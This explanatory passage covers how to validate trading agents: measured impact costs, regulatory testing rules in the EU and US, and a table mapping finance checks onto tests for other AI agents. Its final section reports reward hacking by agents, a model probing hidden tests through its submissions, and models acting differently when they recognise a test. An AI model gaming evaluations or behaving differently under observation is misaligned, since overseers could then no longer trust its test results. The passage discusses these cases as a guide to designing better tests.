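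Take the share from the impact example, with a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $100 million, and let each order take ten minutes. The price moves by about 32 basis points in ten minutes anyway, so the impact cost has to stand out against that noise:

| Order size | Average impact cost | Orders needed for the cost to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.3 basis points | 2,300 |
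| $100,000 | 4.2 basis points | 230 |
| $1 million | 13.3 basis points | 23 |

The agent has to trade about $23 million in total, whether its orders are small or large. With small orders, the test takes a long time and costs roughly $3,000 in impact, while large orders finish it quickly but cost about $31,000. As a compromise, the firm can increase the agent's capital gradually, measuring the cost at one size before moving to the next.

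The agent buys when it expects the price to rise, so its trading may not have caused a rise that happens during the order. To estimate the effect of its trading, the firm can cancel a random half of the orders before sending them and compare the price moves with and without them. This takes about four times as many trading signals for the same precision.

Measured costs are also a better basis than profit for deciding whether to increase an agent's capital. If a firm starts with sixteen worthless agents, doubles an agent's capital after every profitable quarter and closes it after a losing one, it will have one agent left on average after a year, with a perfect record and sixteen times its original capital.

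Live testing takes about six years to confirm a Sharpe ratio of 1, and the market may well change in the meantime. Arnott and colleagues advise against adjusting an agent that performs worse than expected, because fitting the model to its latest losses usually leads to more overfitting.

### What regulators require

EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before deployment, mainly to protect the market. The chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms to run key tests in an environment separate from the systems that handle real orders. This keeps a faulty algorithm away from the exchange during testing, but doesn't by itself make the simulated fills realistic.

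In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading firms. According to the law firm Linklaters, firms have to test and validate each strategy before deployment and after any material change. A material change includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. On that reading, an agent that keeps learning while it trades might need a new test after every update. Firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the messages or trades of the previous six months.

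Macfarlanes, another law firm, points out that the briefing isn't binding, and the underlying rules don't mention AI. But ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

US guidance for banks is more relevant to false backtests. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaces guidance from 2011. It describes testing on other samples and later periods, review by independent experts, and validation before first use. If a bank needs a model urgently, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until it finishes validating the model. The guidance also describes comparing a model's output with real outcomes, which could expose a simulator error that a second backtest would miss.

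But this guidance is voluntary, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It covers other AI models, but it is somewhat unclear whether those include a small trading network trained by reinforcement learning. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the US regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agentic systems.

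### The same tests for other agents

Most of these practices have a counterpart in the training of agents that don't trade:

| In finance | For other agents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purged test period | New tasks, with their answers removed from the agent's reach | A scoring error that all the tasks share |
| Log of all trials | Record of every run, reward and checkpoint | Flaws in the environment |
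| Final test used once | Private tests | Information that leaks out through repeated attempts |
| Null market | Tasks with no honest solution | Shortcuts the agent takes only on solvable tasks |
| Second simulator | Another physics engine, or tests by another team | Errors that both share |
| Random or pessimistic costs | Varied friction, delays and sensor errors | Flaws outside the chosen range |
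| Small real positions | Narrow permissions at first | Harm that appears only with wider access |

A held-out environment has the same weakness as a later test period. If developers had tested the CoastRunners boat on a new course with the same points for hitting targets, it might well have found another place to circle. Timing the boat's race would have revealed the circling even on the original course.

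In coding, removing the answers lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score in Jain's audit. EleutherAI held out kinds of exploit instead of tasks, and its models still used some of the held-out kinds, so a test containing only familiar exploits would have understated the problem.

A coding task whose tests contradict its instructions can serve as a null market. An agent that follows the instructions will fail the tests, so a pass is evidence that the agent prioritized its score over the instructions. The agent could also have misread the instructions, which is a reason to use many such tasks.

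Private tests work only if the agent can't extract information from them. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about METR's hidden tests. Similarly, a test period stops being out-of-sample when a researcher repeatedly checks results on it. A language model might also recognize an artificial task as a test and behave differently.

Staged deployment is harder to copy from finance. A trading firm can start with $10,000 and no borrowed money, so it can lose at most $10,000 on its purchases. Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't limit the damage as reliably, because a coding agent with access to a single server can still delete the only copy of a database.
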